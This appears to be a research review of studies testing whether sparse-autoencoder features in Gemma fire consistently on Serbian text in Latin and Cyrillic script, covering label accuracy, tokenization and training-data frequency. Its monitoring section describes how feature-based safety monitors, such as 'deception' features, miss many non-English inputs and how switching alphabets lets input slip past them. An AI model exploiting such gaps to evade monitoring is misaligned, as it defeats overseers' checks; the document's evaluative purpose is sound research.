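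English has a further advantage because Karne had a language model reword the English sentence and then translate the reworded version into Russian. The English paraphrase is therefore in the same language as one of the two selection texts, and the other selection text is a translation of it.

The advantage from wording seems to be small. The Serbian paraphrases share it, since they are translations of the same English rewording, but at layer 53 their miss rates were only about one percentage point lower than the Serbian originals'. At layer 16 the difference in Latin script was 2.6 points. Sharing a language with a selection text could matter more, but no comparison in the study isolates that effect.

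Selection is a much less likely explanation for the gap between the two Serbian scripts. One selection text is in Latin letters and the other in Cyrillic, so each Serbian script shares an alphabet with one of them. The Russian text might even favour Serbian Cyrillic, because Russian and Serbian are related and similar words look more alike in the same alphabet. The features still miss Cyrillic more, so the smaller ratio of 1.35 is better evidence than the headline figure.

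Misses within English are not unusual either. Tian and colleagues kept the language and script the same and tested features on new texts resembling the features' own examples. In SAEs with 65,000 features, each feature fired on an average of 92% to 94% of these texts. In SAEs with a million features, the average was 85% to 87%. These results imply miss rates of about 6% to 15%, close to the English range in Karne's table. The two tests differ in an important way, because Tian and colleagues imitated mainly a feature's strongest examples, whereas Karne's sentences only had to activate the feature at all. Still, a miss rate for Serbian should be judged against a baseline well above zero.

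### Was the concept in the sentence?

The test assumes that a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on the English sentence because the sentence was about Olympic athletes. The procedure described so far never checks this, since it uses the label only to confirm that the label describes content.

Karne therefore examined 60 misses by hand, 15 from each layer, split between the two scripts and with no feature used twice. The questions were whether the label described the feature's top examples and whether the labelled concept was present in the sentence that the feature had missed:

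| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the label describe the top examples? | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| Is the concept in the missed sentence? | 42% | 17% | 42% |

The labels mostly fit the examples they came from, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences (46% to 70%). Without the "partly" answers, the figure falls to 42%. Karne was the only judge and could see which script each feature had missed, so another judge might have judged the cases differently.

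In some of the published examples, the label fits the sentence poorly. A feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired in English, Russian and Serbian Latin on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners whose demands were unclear. Another, labelled "historical events", fired on a sentence about a photographer who died in hospital. The label "Olympic athletes" fits the sentence about a visually impaired skier only loosely, since such skiers compete at the Paralympics. Other labels fit well, such as "mice" for a sentence about mice, though that feature did not fire on the Cyrillic version.

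If the label is right, the feature should not activate on text where the concept is absent. The lack of activation in Serbian is therefore consistent with the label, but the English and Russian activations contradict it. They show that the label was already too narrow or wrong before anyone changed the language or script. The Serbian result is not evidence that a feature for the labelled concept fails in Serbian. If the feature activates in only one of the two scripts, it still violates script invariance, but what it represents has not been identified.

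It would be tempting to conclude that the true miss rate is 58% of the reported one, but the hand check covered only misses. Suppose that the overall miss rate is m, that the concept is present in a share a of the misses, and that it is present in a share b of the cases where the feature fired. Among the sentences that contain the concept, the miss rate is then

a·m / (a·m + b·(1 − m)).

For Cyrillic at layer 53, m is 34.6%, and a is about 58% if the pooled figure applies to that layer. If the labels fit the successes no better than the misses, b is also 58% and the miss rate stays at 34.6%. If b is 90%, the miss rate drops to about 25%. Checking the labels on a sample of successes would narrow this range. The English paraphrases need the same check before the comparison with English can be corrected.

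In early trials, Tian and colleagues gave the language model that wrote their test texts both the feature's examples and its automatic label. Including the label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They attributed this to labels that were too general or imprecise, and left the labels out. Their measure therefore attributes a miss to the feature alone, while a miss on Karne's measure can be due to the feature or the label.

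A feature can also have conflicting labels. For feature 28 at layer 31, Neuronpedia lists "Russian and other languages", "questions about gifts or context" and "numbers and measurements". Whether a researcher includes this feature in the test could depend on which label they retrieve.

Repeating the test also requires labels and activations from the same SAE, because feature numbers do not carry over from one SAE to another. Neuronpedia's page for feature 28 specifies a medium-sparsity SAE, whereas Karne describes the SAEs in the main analysis as the sparser kind. A mix-up is unlikely, since unrelated labels would hardly have fitted 58% of the missed sentences, but the description could still cause confusion.

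### Monitoring a model by its labels

AI developers have begun to use features like these in safety work. Google DeepMind's online demonstration of the SAEs from McDougall and colleagues focuses on safety-relevant features in Gemma 3. Anthropic reported in the system card released with one of its models that it had tried SAE features as practical tools when assessing the model's alignment.

Karne warns that a feature labelled "deception" or "violent content" might detect the concept mainly in English, respond more weakly in Russian and more weakly still in Serbian Cyrillic. Someone who relied on the label would not know this, and if they tested the feature only in English, it would appear to work.

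Suppose that a monitor watched a single feature with the miss rates measured at layer 53. Of every 100 relevant Serbian sentences, it would overlook about 26 in Latin script and 35 in Cyrillic. A user could slip past it somewhat more often just by switching alphabets. These figures are only a rough guide to a real monitor, for several reasons:

- Karne read only the last token. A monitor could check every token and catch a feature that fired earlier in the sentence.
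- The English rate of 7.3% is too optimistic, because the test included only sentences whose English original had already activated the feature.
- The published examples have labels such as "tourism" and "musical instruments". Features for deception may be more or less consistent.
- The hand check suggests that a monitor would also raise false alarms, since the features often fire on sentences without the labelled concept.

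*A Universal Vibe?* (2026) also reports uneven responses outside Serbian. A feature associated with slang fired on 59.9% of English slang sentences but only 24.0% of Hebrew ones. It also fired on fewer literal sentences in Hebrew (2.8%, against 7.8% in English), so it was about equally selective in both languages. However, the sentences were not matched pairs, and the slang itself may have differed.

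*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) summarizes earlier research on the refusal direction, the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing a request. One study found nearly parallel refusal directions in 14 languages, while another found that the English refusal signal carried over only weakly to four African languages. These directions are not SAE features, but the results give no reason to assume that safety-related signals always carry over.

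The problem extends beyond language. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examined features for whether a question is answerable and found that they transferred inconsistently from one kind of question to another.

A monitor can use many features without relying on their labels. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a system that detects names, addresses and other personal data in messages to a shopping company's AI agent. Goodfire trained an SAE on English and Japanese text, then trained a classifier on the SAE's features, using examples with the personal data marked. The classifier learns from the examples which features matter, so a wrong feature label doesn't affect its output. If one feature fails to respond to a piece of personal data, others may still respond.

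In Goodfire's tests on data like the training examples, this approach beat classifiers trained on raw activations when tested on Japanese and on both languages combined, but not on English alone. Measuring performance separately for each language is the part most worth copying, since it would reveal a weakness in Japanese. Tests of a Serbian monitor could likewise report performance separately for each script.

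Karne proposes two changes to automatic labelling but has not tested either. One is to show the labelling model top examples from several languages. The examples on Neuronpedia's page for feature 28 come from the Pile, a large and mostly English text collection. Adding Serbian text to the collection might change little, because the strongest English examples could still fill the list. Reserving places in the list for each language and script would avoid this. The resulting label could describe the feature's range more accurately, but the feature would still fail to activate on the same sentences.

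The other proposal is to flag features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts. Script pairs suit this because they need no translator. A researcher could run thousands of them through a model and publish each feature's miss rate in each script beside its label. For the disease feature, this would show whether the Latin-script miss is a single odd case or part of a pattern. A flag would not show whether the label was right in the first place, so researchers would still need the hand check, or a version of it in which a language model judges whether each sentence contains the concept.

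Newer tools also need such tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that turns a model's activations directly into text, without separate features to label. Karne points out that these descriptions, too, may be accurate for the inputs on which researchers developed them and fail without warning on others. Researchers could check for this by comparing the descriptions the method produces for the same sentence in each script.

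## How tokenization can distort the comparison

Transliterating a sentence changes the tokens that a language model processes as well as the letters. *Can Cyrillic survive the age of AI?*, a blog post that compares language models on the two Serbian alphabets, reports that OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer splits a quotation from *Fight Club* into 25 tokens in Serbian Latin and 30 in Serbian Cyrillic. Because the counts differ, a word late in the quotation also has a different position in the token sequence.

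The extra Cyrillic tokens come from the data the tokenizer was trained on. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new one. Frequent strings therefore become long tokens, while rarer ones stay in pieces. The alphabet itself matters less. In Karne's June data, Gemma-3-27B's tokenizer uses 1.88 tokens per word for Russian in Cyrillic and 1.98 for Serbian in Latin script.

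In *An Analysis of the Training Data Impact for Domain-Adapted Tokenizer Performances*, Bogdanović, Frtunić Gligorijević and colleagues (2025) compared six tokenizers on Serbian legal texts in Cyrillic. Their own tokenizer, trained on data that was half legal text, used 54.6% fewer tokens than the tokenizer of BERTić, a model for Serbian and the languages closest to it. They attribute BERTić's high count to the text used to train its tokenizer, although its smaller vocabulary probably contributes too.

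### Identity, count and fragmentation

Three properties of the tokens could make features differ between the scripts, even if the model represents the meaning in the same way:

- identity, meaning which tokens the model receives;
- count, meaning how many there are in the whole sentence;
- fragmentation, meaning how many pieces each word is in.

Token identity matters because a feature tied to particular strings stops firing when the letters change. Ma and colleagues measured how much of a feature's total activation came from its top 30 tokens. The share was above half for 30% to 78% of their top-ranked candidate reasoning features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* reports that single-token features were 46 times rarer in Llama Scope SAEs than in Gemma Scope SAEs for models of similar size. Karne's main study used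 the successor to Gemma Scope and the replication on Llama used Llama Scope, so token identity may affect one more than the other.

The number of tokens in a sentence determines how many the model can draw on by the end of it. In the June study, the last token is on average at about position 40 in Latin script and 45 in Cyrillic.

Fragmentation affects how the model arrives at a word's meaning. The model has a learned vector for the whole word *bolest* if it is a single token, but the early layers have to combine the pieces if it is split into three. Both versions of a script pair have the same words, so the version with more tokens also has more pieces per word on average. But two versions with 40 tokens each might still split the word for disease differently, and that word probably matters most to a disease feature.

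The June study's figures show why these properties are hard to separate from other explanations. The miss rates are averages over the four layers in the label test:

| Text | Tokens per word | Tokens per sentence | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 1.23 | 27.4 | 10.1% |
| Russian translation | 1.88 | 35.8 | 15.3% |
| Serbian, Latin | 1.98 | 39.5 | 22.2% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic | 2.26 | 45.0 | 26.1% |

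Karne explains the order of the miss rates by how common each form is in training text. Fragmentation puts the four texts in the same order because tokenizers give longer tokens to common text, so four averages cannot distinguish the two explanations. Fragmentation does not fit the miss rates perfectly, since Russian and Serbian Latin differ by only 0.1 tokens per word but their miss rates are almost seven points apart. Some of that difference may arise because the selected features had to fire on a Russian paraphrase.

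### What the correlation check covers

Karne tested whether token count explains the overlap between scripts. For each of the 300 Serbian sentences, Karne subtracted the Latin token count from the Cyrillic one and compared the result with the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of active features, averaged over all layers. The differences ranged from −3 to 19 tokens, with a mean of 5.4. Pairs with a larger difference tended to overlap slightly less (r = −0.17, p = 0.003). The difference in count accounts for about 3% of the variation in overlap (r² = 0.03). The 95% interval for r runs from about −0.28 to −0.06, so the true share is unlikely to exceed 8%.

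Karne also found almost no correlation (r = 0.03) between the difference in token count and the size of the sets of active features, so longer token sequences don't seem to activate systematically more or fewer features.

The check is good evidence that token count has little effect on which sentence pairs overlap more than others. It cannot rule out tokenization as the driver of the overlap, though Karne says it does, because a correlation can only reveal effects that vary from pair to pair. Transliteration replaces nearly every word token in all 300 pairs. If this lowered the similarity of every pair by 0.2, the correlation with token count would not change.

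Sentence length may also hide part of the effect of token count. Cyrillic adds about 0.28 tokens per word, so a 10-word sentence gains about 3 tokens and a 30-word sentence about 8. If longer sentences share more features, as Anthropic's preliminary note on translated paragraphs suggests, the sentences with the largest difference in token count will also have more overlap because of their length. Dividing the difference in token count by the number of words would remove most of this problem.

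Averaging over layers could also hide an effect of fragmentation. The effect might occur mainly in the early layers, where the model combines pieces into words, and an average over 62 layers would dilute it.

The March study's check is weaker. Karne reported that the scripts differed by only 1 or 2 tokens on average and that the difference was unrelated to overlap (r = 0.055, p = 0.188), and concluded that the tokenizer does not systematically produce longer sequences for one script. The June data contradict that conclusion, and the short March sentences probably left less room for a difference. The p-value is also misleading. A correlation of 0.055 gives p = 0.188 only with about 570 data points, but there were only 30 original sentences, so Karne probably counted each sentence once for every model and layer. With 30 independent sentences, the true correlation could be anywhere from about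 −0.3 to 0.4.

Neither check concerns miss rates. At layer 53, features miss Serbian Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Serbian Latin, and the additional fragmentation is an obvious possible cause. One argument against this is that the tokens are the same at every layer, yet the ratio is only 1.02 at layer 16. If fragmentation were the whole explanation, its effect would have to grow in later layers.

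A more direct test would use Karne's existing feature-sentence pairs. For each pair, a researcher would find the word that expresses the concept and count its tokens in each script. They would then check whether features fail to activate on only the Cyrillic version more often when the Cyrillic word is split into more tokens.

### The shared final token

The March paper's claim that the two scripts share "no tokens whatsoever" is true of ordinary Serbian words but not of whole sentences. Even letters that look identical, such as Latin *a* and Cyrillic *а*, are separate characters to a computer, so they don't produce a common token. But both versions of a sentence keep the same punctuation and digits, such as the 34 in a June sentence about overheating incidents.

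The most important shared token is probably the full stop, because both studies read features at the last token. If a sentence ends in a full stop that the tokenizer treats as a separate token, Karne compares the same token in both scripts. Neither paper discusses this, so the size of its effect on the results has to be inferred, but there are reasons to expect some effect.

One reason is how SAEs learn. Wang and colleagues point out that standard SAEs learn to reproduce the model's state at individual tokens, as does a variant that encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar features. At a full stop, some active features presumably represent the full stop itself or the end of a sentence, and these would match across scripts.

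In Karne's results, the overlap between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases drops early, which may be because the sentences end in the same token. At the very start, the last token has taken in little from the rest of the sentence, so there is no other obvious reason for sentences with no words in common to overlap more there. If this explanation is right, unrelated sentences should show the same early drop.

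The full stop cannot explain the main finding, though, because unrelated sentences normally end in one too. Features that fire on any full stop are already part of the March study's baseline, so they raise the absolute figures but not the difference between related and unrelated sentences. The full stop is a bigger concern for the 270M model, because its baseline was nearly as high as its overlap for the same sentence.

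Some simple controls would settle how much the shared full stop matters:

- Check how many pairs end in the same token, which takes a few lines of code.
- Delete the final punctuation from every text, including the unrelated sentences, and repeat the comparison. The last token would then belong to a word and differ between the scripts. The model might treat the sentence as unfinished, but this would apply equally to both versions.
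- Compare features at the end of each word. Transliteration preserves the order of the words, so the fifth word in one version always corresponds to the fifth in the other. Translations rarely line up so neatly. Researchers could then report the overlap for words separately from the overlap for digits and punctuation.

### Changing the tokens but not the text

The complementary control keeps the text and changes only how it is divided into tokens. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "cat" with a space before it. This may be a single token, but the vocabulary also allows a space followed by "cat", or a space, "c" and "at", and all three decode to the same text. The tokenizer always chooses the same division, called the canonical one, so a model's training data contains almost nothing else.

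Zheng and colleagues gave three models 20 benchmarks with the text divided at random into finer pieces, and again with every character as its own token. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, extended the idea to six tasks and 27 languages, including Serbian in Cyrillic. The table gives the share of their usual performance that the models kept:

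| Study | Model (all instruction-tuned) | Random division | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Qwen3-8B | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2% | 59.0% |

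The much-cited 93.4% is the best result in English, not a typical one. Llama-3.1-8B, which was tested in both studies, kept less of its performance across the 27 languages than in English, but the studies also used different benchmarks and methods of random division. Ghosh and Jyothi found that languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into more pieces tend to be more sensitive. They did not separate this from other possible causes, such as how much text in each language the models were trained on.

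To separate the effect of token boundaries from that of token count, they tested multiple-choice science questions using only alternative tokenizations at most 5% longer than the canonical one. English accuracy hardly changed, from 88.0% to 87.9%. Serbian fell from 77.6% to 75.0%, and Croatian, which is close to Serbian but written in Latin script, fell from 77.3% to 74.2%. Different boundaries can therefore lower accuracy somewhat even when the token count is nearly the same, and the drop seems to be similar in the two alphabets. Accuracy rose to 81.3% for Serbian tokenizations slightly shorter than the canonical one, but these are rare, so this figure probably comes from few questions.

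Benchmark scores measure whether a model can still answer, but they don't identify which features are active. Another of Ghosh and Jyothi's experiments is closer to Karne's method. They used the final layer's activations at the last token of each FLORES-200 sentence to find that sentence's translation in another language. Changing the token boundaries made retrieval less accurate in all three models, and Gemma-3-12B was especially sensitive. The last token often stayed the same because a full stop can't be split, but its activations still changed enough to harm retrieval.

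Thai suffered most, while Chinese and Japanese were fairly robust. All three are written without spaces between words, but Thai sentences normally have no full stop. A fixed last token may have kept the activations more stable in Chinese and Japanese, but the study did not test this.

Zheng and colleagues also found that models can recognize an unusually divided word without treating it as normal. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B repeated such words correctly 90.8% of the time. When it had to choose between a real misspelling and a correctly spelled but oddly divided word, it picked the misspelling 48.2% of the time, about chance level. A sentence with new token boundaries might therefore activate features for typing errors, which would lower the overlap for a reason unrelated to the sentence's meaning.

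### Crossing script with segmentation

A researcher can equalize the token counts of the two scripts without changing the content by dividing both versions at the same places. Karne writes that nobody could do this, but that is true only if each text has to keep its canonical tokens. In an invented example, the tokenizer splits the Latin word as *bol·est* and the Cyrillic one as *б·оле·ст*. Using every cut from either version gives *b·ol·e·st* and *б·ол·е·ст*, with four tokens each. If the vocabulary lacks one of the pieces, the researcher cuts it further in both scripts, down to single letters if necessary. The exceptions are љ, њ and џ, which each correspond to two Latin letters. Those two letters should stay together where the vocabulary has a token for the pair.

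This produces four versions of every sentence:

| | Canonical tokens | Matched cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Latin | L₀ | L₁ |
| Cyrillic | C₀ | C₁ |

Karne compared L₀ with C₀, which differ in token identity, count and fragmentation. L₁ and C₁ have the same token count and fragment each word in the same way, so they differ only in token identity. Comparing L₀ with L₁, or C₀ with C₁, measures the effect of changing token boundaries within one script.

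The first overlap comparison is between J(L₀, L₁) and J(L₀, C₀). If splitting a Latin sentence into different tokens changes as many features as writing it in Cyrillic does, much of the apparent effect of script may come from any unfamiliar sequence of tokens. If J(L₁, C₁) is higher than J(L₀, C₀), differences in token count and fragmentation may have lowered the overlap between scripts. But L₁ and C₁ might also overlap more because both activate features for misspelled text. Measuring the overlap between unrelated sentences split just as finely would show how much of the increase comes from such features.

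The same four versions could explain the gap in miss rates. Let m be the miss rate. At layer 53, m(C₀) is 9 points higher than m(L₀). The change in the gap is

[m(C₁) − m(L₁)] − [m(C₀) − m(L₀)].

If fragmentation causes the whole gap, matched cuts should close it, and the result should be about −9 points. If the result is close to zero, fragmentation is probably not the cause, and the model's lesser exposure to Cyrillic becomes a more likely explanation. Researchers should report both miss rates alongside the difference, because the finer cuts will probably raise both, and the gap could close just because the features had nearly stopped firing in both scripts.

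The matched cuts should leave the pieces as large as possible, because Zheng and colleagues found that performance generally falls as pieces get smaller. Dividing everything into single letters would be simpler, but it lowered Gemma-3-12B's performance by about a fifth in Ghosh and Jyothi's tests. The 27B model may lose less, since larger models were usually more robust in the tests where they compared sizes.

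Even with coarse cuts, the comparison is uneven because the model has seen canonical Cyrillic tokens in training but has hardly ever seen Latin words split to match them. The unfamiliar splits, as well as the number of tokens, could therefore cause extra misses in L₁. Testing several random splits with the same number of tokens per word would show how much the results depend on where the words are split. No study seems to have tried this design on Serbian, although it needs no new sentences, translations or SAEs.

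## How often, and in what settings, each script appears in training text

A language model learns to read a script only from text in that script. Karne uses this to explain why features miss Serbian Cyrillic more often than Serbian Latin. If most Serbian text online is in Latin letters, the model has seen *болест* used to mean disease less often than *bolest*. The explanation is plausible, but nobody outside Google can count the Serbian text in Gemma 3's training data, and public counts are unreliable. A script may also be common in some kinds of text and rare in others, which can affect features differently.

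### How rarity could silence a feature

Training on Latin-script text about disease teaches a model little about how the Cyrillic tokens for disease fit together. If those tokens are rare in the training text, the signal for disease that reaches the later layers may be weaker or noisier, even though those layers could use it.

The SAE then applies a threshold, which some features exceed only narrowly. Judging by the margins Karne measured at layer 31, a script that weakened every active feature by 10% would turn off roughly 12% of them, and a 40% weakening would turn off half. A fairly small loss of strength could therefore produce a gap like the nine points between the scripts at layer 53, if the features there are about as close to their thresholds.

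Researchers could check this by looking at a missed feature's value before the SAE applies the threshold. A value just below the threshold would suggest that the model represented the concept weakly, while a value near zero would suggest that the model did not recognize the concept or that the feature did not respond to it in that script. Karne raises another possibility, that a more general feature fires in place of the missing one because the model is less certain about the rarer form. For example, a feature for animals might fire where the one for mice does not.

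A script's share of the training text is the same for every layer, so rarity alone doesn't explain why the script gap grows with depth. Karne suggests that deeper layers specialize more in particular written forms and may favour the ones the model has seen most, but says the data cannot establish this.

### Counting Serbian by script

Karne's two papers differ on how common each script is. The March paper says that Serbian speakers use both almost equally often in everyday life, and Karne infers that any large training corpus will contain the same concepts in both. The June paper cites an estimate of about 70:30 in favour of Latin, which Serbia's internet domain registry published in 2016. Both could be right, since everyday use includes handwriting, schoolbooks and street signs. The web matters more for a language model, but the registry's figure is ten years old and estimates usage rather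 than counting training text.

Serbian is rare online in either script. According to Common Crawl figures cited by Karne, English is the main language of 40–45% of recent pages in that public web archive, Russian of 6–7% and Serbian of 0.2–0.27%. If 70% of the Serbian pages are in Latin script and 30% in Cyrillic, Cyrillic Serbian would make up less than 0.1% of all pages.

Large public corpora ought to settle the split between scripts, but their labels are misleading. The table compares word counts from *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes the FineWeb 2 corpus, with those that Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, report for a collection of South Slavic web text:

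| Label | FineWeb 2 (billion words) | South Slavic collection (billion words) |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian, Cyrillic | 2.86 | 3.71 for both scripts |
| Serbian, Latin | Not among the 80 largest entries | Included above |
| Bosnian | 9.09 | 1.01 |
| Croatian | 6.61 | 3.01 |

In the FineWeb 2 column, Serbian is almost entirely in Cyrillic, and there is three times as much Bosnian as Serbian. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues point out that this doesn't match the number of speakers, and they suspect errors in language identification. For their own collection, they assign every text from a national domain, such as Croatia's .hr, to that country's language, and use a specialized classifier only for domains like .com.

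In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) tested GlotLID, the language identifier behind FineWeb 2. It recognized 24% of Serbian Twitter users who wrote in Latin script and 32% of Serbian parliamentary sentences in Latin script. On a set of 110 web texts it recognized only 4%, but these were hard cases that another identifier had mislabelled. A second large corpus, HPLT 3.0, had no category for Latin-script Serbian. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) reports that most such text ended up under Bosnian and some under Croatian. Annotators who inspected the corpus's Bosnian texts found that half were Serbian.

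Together, the two corpora in the table still give a rough estimate of the Cyrillic share of Serbian text. Serbian makes up 48% of the Serbian, Bosnian and Croatian text in the South Slavic collection. If the same share holds in FineWeb 2, about 8.9 billion of its 18.6 billion words in these languages are Serbian. The 2.86 billion Cyrillic words would then be 32% of the Serbian total, which is close to the registry's 30%. The estimate assumes that the two corpora sample the web similarly and that GlotLID recognizes Cyrillic Serbian reliably. It suggests that Serbian text in Latin script outnumbers Cyrillic by roughly two to one.

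### Croatian and Bosnian text

A language model can learn much of the vocabulary of Latin-script Serbian from text labelled Croatian. Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian speakers can mostly understand one another, and a great many words have the same spelling in Latin script. There are also regular differences, such as Serbian *mleko* ("milk") and *videti* ("to see") for Croatian *mlijeko* and *vidjeti*.

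Adding the Bosnian and Croatian entries in FineWeb 2 gives 15.7 billion Latin-script words, whichever of the languages they are in. That is 5.5 times the Serbian Cyrillic count, so the model's exposure to the two scripts is probably more uneven than the split within Serbian suggests. Russian adds to the model's exposure to Cyrillic, with 589 billion words in FineWeb 2, but it shares far less of its vocabulary and grammar with Serbian than Croatian does.

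These counts also allow a rough check on whether frequency can explain the size of the script gap. Russian is about a hundred times as common in FineWeb 2 as Latin-script Serbian, which has an estimated six billion words. At layer 53, the miss rate rises by 10 points from Russian to Latin-script Serbian and by another 9 points from Latin-script to Cyrillic Serbian, although the second step only halves the amount of text. Adding Croatian and Bosnian text to the Latin-script count makes the two steps less uneven, with factors of about 37 and 5.5, but the second still has an unexpectedly large effect.

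The true step from Russian to Serbian is probably smaller than measured, because Karne selected features that fire on a Russian paraphrase. Frequency could still account for the whole gap if misses increase especially fast once a form becomes very rare. Otherwise, something else probably contributes, such as the extra tokens in Cyrillic.

### Comparing languages with different majority scripts

Tests on Serbian alone cannot show whether features work better on the more common script or on Latin script, because both explanations predict more misses in Cyrillic. Latin might have an advantage of its own because English uses it, and models seem to treat it as a kind of internal default.

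Kazakh can separate the effect of frequency from a general advantage for Latin script, because people write it mostly in Cyrillic. Features should miss the Latin version more often if frequency matters, but the Cyrillic version more often, as in Serbian, if Latin has a general advantage. Crimean Tatar, which is mostly in Latin, should resemble Serbian in either case. Uzbek has similar amounts of both scripts, so it should show little difference unless Latin has an advantage.

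Both effects could exist at once. Let d be the Cyrillic miss rate minus the Latin miss rate, and let L and C be the amounts of training text in Latin and Cyrillic. A simple model is

d = a + b·log(L/C),

where a is the general advantage of Latin and b is the effect of relative frequency. For Uzbek, L/C is close to 1, so the logarithm is close to zero and d mostly measures a. Languages with a clear majority script would then show how large b is.

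No feature-level study of these languages seems to exist, but Isbarov and colleagues ran the same comparison on answers to exam questions in TUMLU. The scores date from early 2025 and the models are now well behind the best available, so the differences between scripts are more useful than the absolute scores:

| | Crimean Tatar | Kazakh | Uzbek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin words in FineWeb 2 (million) | 21.4 | 0 | 617 |
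| Cyrillic words in FineWeb 2 (million) | 1.9 | 1,837 | 492 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Latin / Cyrillic | 80.0% / 66.1% | 78.0% / 82.7% | 68.6% / 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Latin / Cyrillic | 61.8% / 47.6% | 54.1% / 64.3% | 50.4% / 51.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B, Latin / Cyrillic | 49.8% / 43.5% | 46.3% / 58.5% | 36.9% / 39.4% |

All three models do better in Latin on Crimean Tatar and better in Cyrillic on Kazakh. On Uzbek the scripts differ by at most 2.5 points, which is within the noise for a test with about 100 questions in each of seven subjects. Script frequency predicts this pattern. A general advantage for Latin may still exist, but it is too small to outweigh the advantage Cyrillic has as the majority script for Kazakh.

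Uyghur, which people write almost entirely in Arabic script, mostly fits this pattern too. The same three models scored between 2.7 and 6.3 points higher in Arabic script than in Latin. Llama 3.1 70B was an exception, scoring 41.3% in Latin script and 28.5% in Arabic script.

As with Serbian, related languages make the counts harder to interpret. Crimean Tatar resembles Turkish, which has 42 billion words in FineWeb 2, all in Latin script. Isbarov and colleagues found that models often answered Crimean Tatar questions in a mixture of the two languages. The Latin advantage on Crimean Tatar may therefore come mostly from Turkish. Related languages may also explain why Claude lost less than five points on Latin-script Kazakh, despite a count of zero. When the questions were in that script, the language detector often misclassified the models' answers as Tatar.

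A researcher could test whether individual features follow the same pattern by running the TUMLU questions through an open model and comparing miss rates in the two scripts, using features chosen from English and Russian, as Karne did. Kazakh would be the most informative case. If features missed its Latin version more often, the Serbian result would be much harder to attribute to the alphabet.

Text in the majority script will tend to be split into fewer tokens as well as being more common in training, so rarity and fragmentation predict the same reversal in Kazakh. Adding more languages to the comparison would not fix this, but splitting both versions into matching pieces would help to separate the two effects.

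### Training a model on an invented script

A researcher who trains the model can choose how common each script is in the training text. The simplest way is to copy part of that text into an invented script that no other text uses, keeping the words, grammar and topics the same.

Experiments of this kind began with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) introduced "Fake-English", which replaces every character in English text with one a fixed distance away in the computer's character table. Models trained on Fake-English and a real language could learn a task in one and perform it in the other, although the two had no word pieces in common. Fake-English transferred to Spanish, Hindi and Russian almost as well as real English did.

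In another experiment reported there, the training text preserved only how often each word occurred, and the model learned almost nothing that transferred between languages. A model apparently cannot match words across scripts from their frequency alone and needs examples of them in context. If so, a rare script has to appear in enough varied contexts, and a list of its words would not be enough.

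Changing characters can also change how the tokenizer divides a word. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality*, avoided this by tokenizing the English text first. Their vocabulary had 2,048 numbered tokens, and they created a second version of the text by adding 2,048 to every token's number, so token 17 became token 2,065. The copy therefore had the same token boundaries as the original but shared no tokens with it, a degree of control that real script pairs never offer.

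These early experiments were small. *When is BERT Multilingual?* (2021) notes that Dufter and Schütze trained on 228,000 words and measured how similar the two versions' representations were, not whether the model could transfer a task. Its own experiments used about a thousand times as much text and found that transfer depends on how well the model aligns the representations of corresponding tokens. This gives some support to the frequency explanation, since a model has fewer opportunities to learn this alignment for a rare script.

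No study seems to have used SAEs to test an invented script while varying how common the script is in training text. A researcher could train several copies of a small model on the same text, with 50%, 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the documents in the invented script. They would then train an SAE on each model, select features that fire on ordinary English sentences, and measure how often those features fail to fire on the same sentences in the invented script. At 50%, there should be almost no difference between the scripts. If failures increased as the script became rarer, frequency would be the cause, because the meaning and token boundaries would be the same.

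Two variations would make the result more useful:

- Train a second SAE on equal amounts of both scripts, leaving the model unchanged. If the misses largely disappeared, the first SAE's training data would be to blame. If they remained, the model itself would be the more likely cause.
- Change the total amount of text while keeping the invented script's share at 1%. This would show whether features need a certain number of examples or a certain proportion. A large model might handle Serbian Cyrillic well because it has seen billions of words, even if they are a tiny fraction of the total.

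A small model could show how steeply misses increase with rarity in the training text, which is uncertain from the Serbian counts, though it would not reproduce everything about Gemma 3.

### Script as a sign of region

In real text, scripts differ in frequency, but a script can also show where the writer comes from. Chinese is the clearest example, because writers in mainland China (Simplified) and Taiwan (Traditional) also use different words for some things. For example, a pineapple is *boluo* in mainland China and *fengli* in Taiwan.

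*Characterizing Bias* gave 11 models definitions of 110 items that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan, and asked for the word. The prompts had the same meaning in both scripts, but the correct answer was the mainland term for Simplified prompts and the Taiwanese term for Traditional ones. The average model repeatedly gave the mainland term for 37.5 of the 110 items when prompted in Traditional, but repeatedly gave the Taiwanese term for only 4.4 when prompted in Simplified. The mainland terms for these items were also more common in the public corpora that the study used as a stand-in for training data.

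This is a problem for script invariance as a test. A feature that helps produce *boluo* should be stronger after the Simplified prompt, and one that helps produce *fengli* should be stronger after the Traditional prompt. A feature for pineapples in general should respond equally to both. The risk of confusing these features is greatest at the last token, where Karne reads them and the model predicts the next word.

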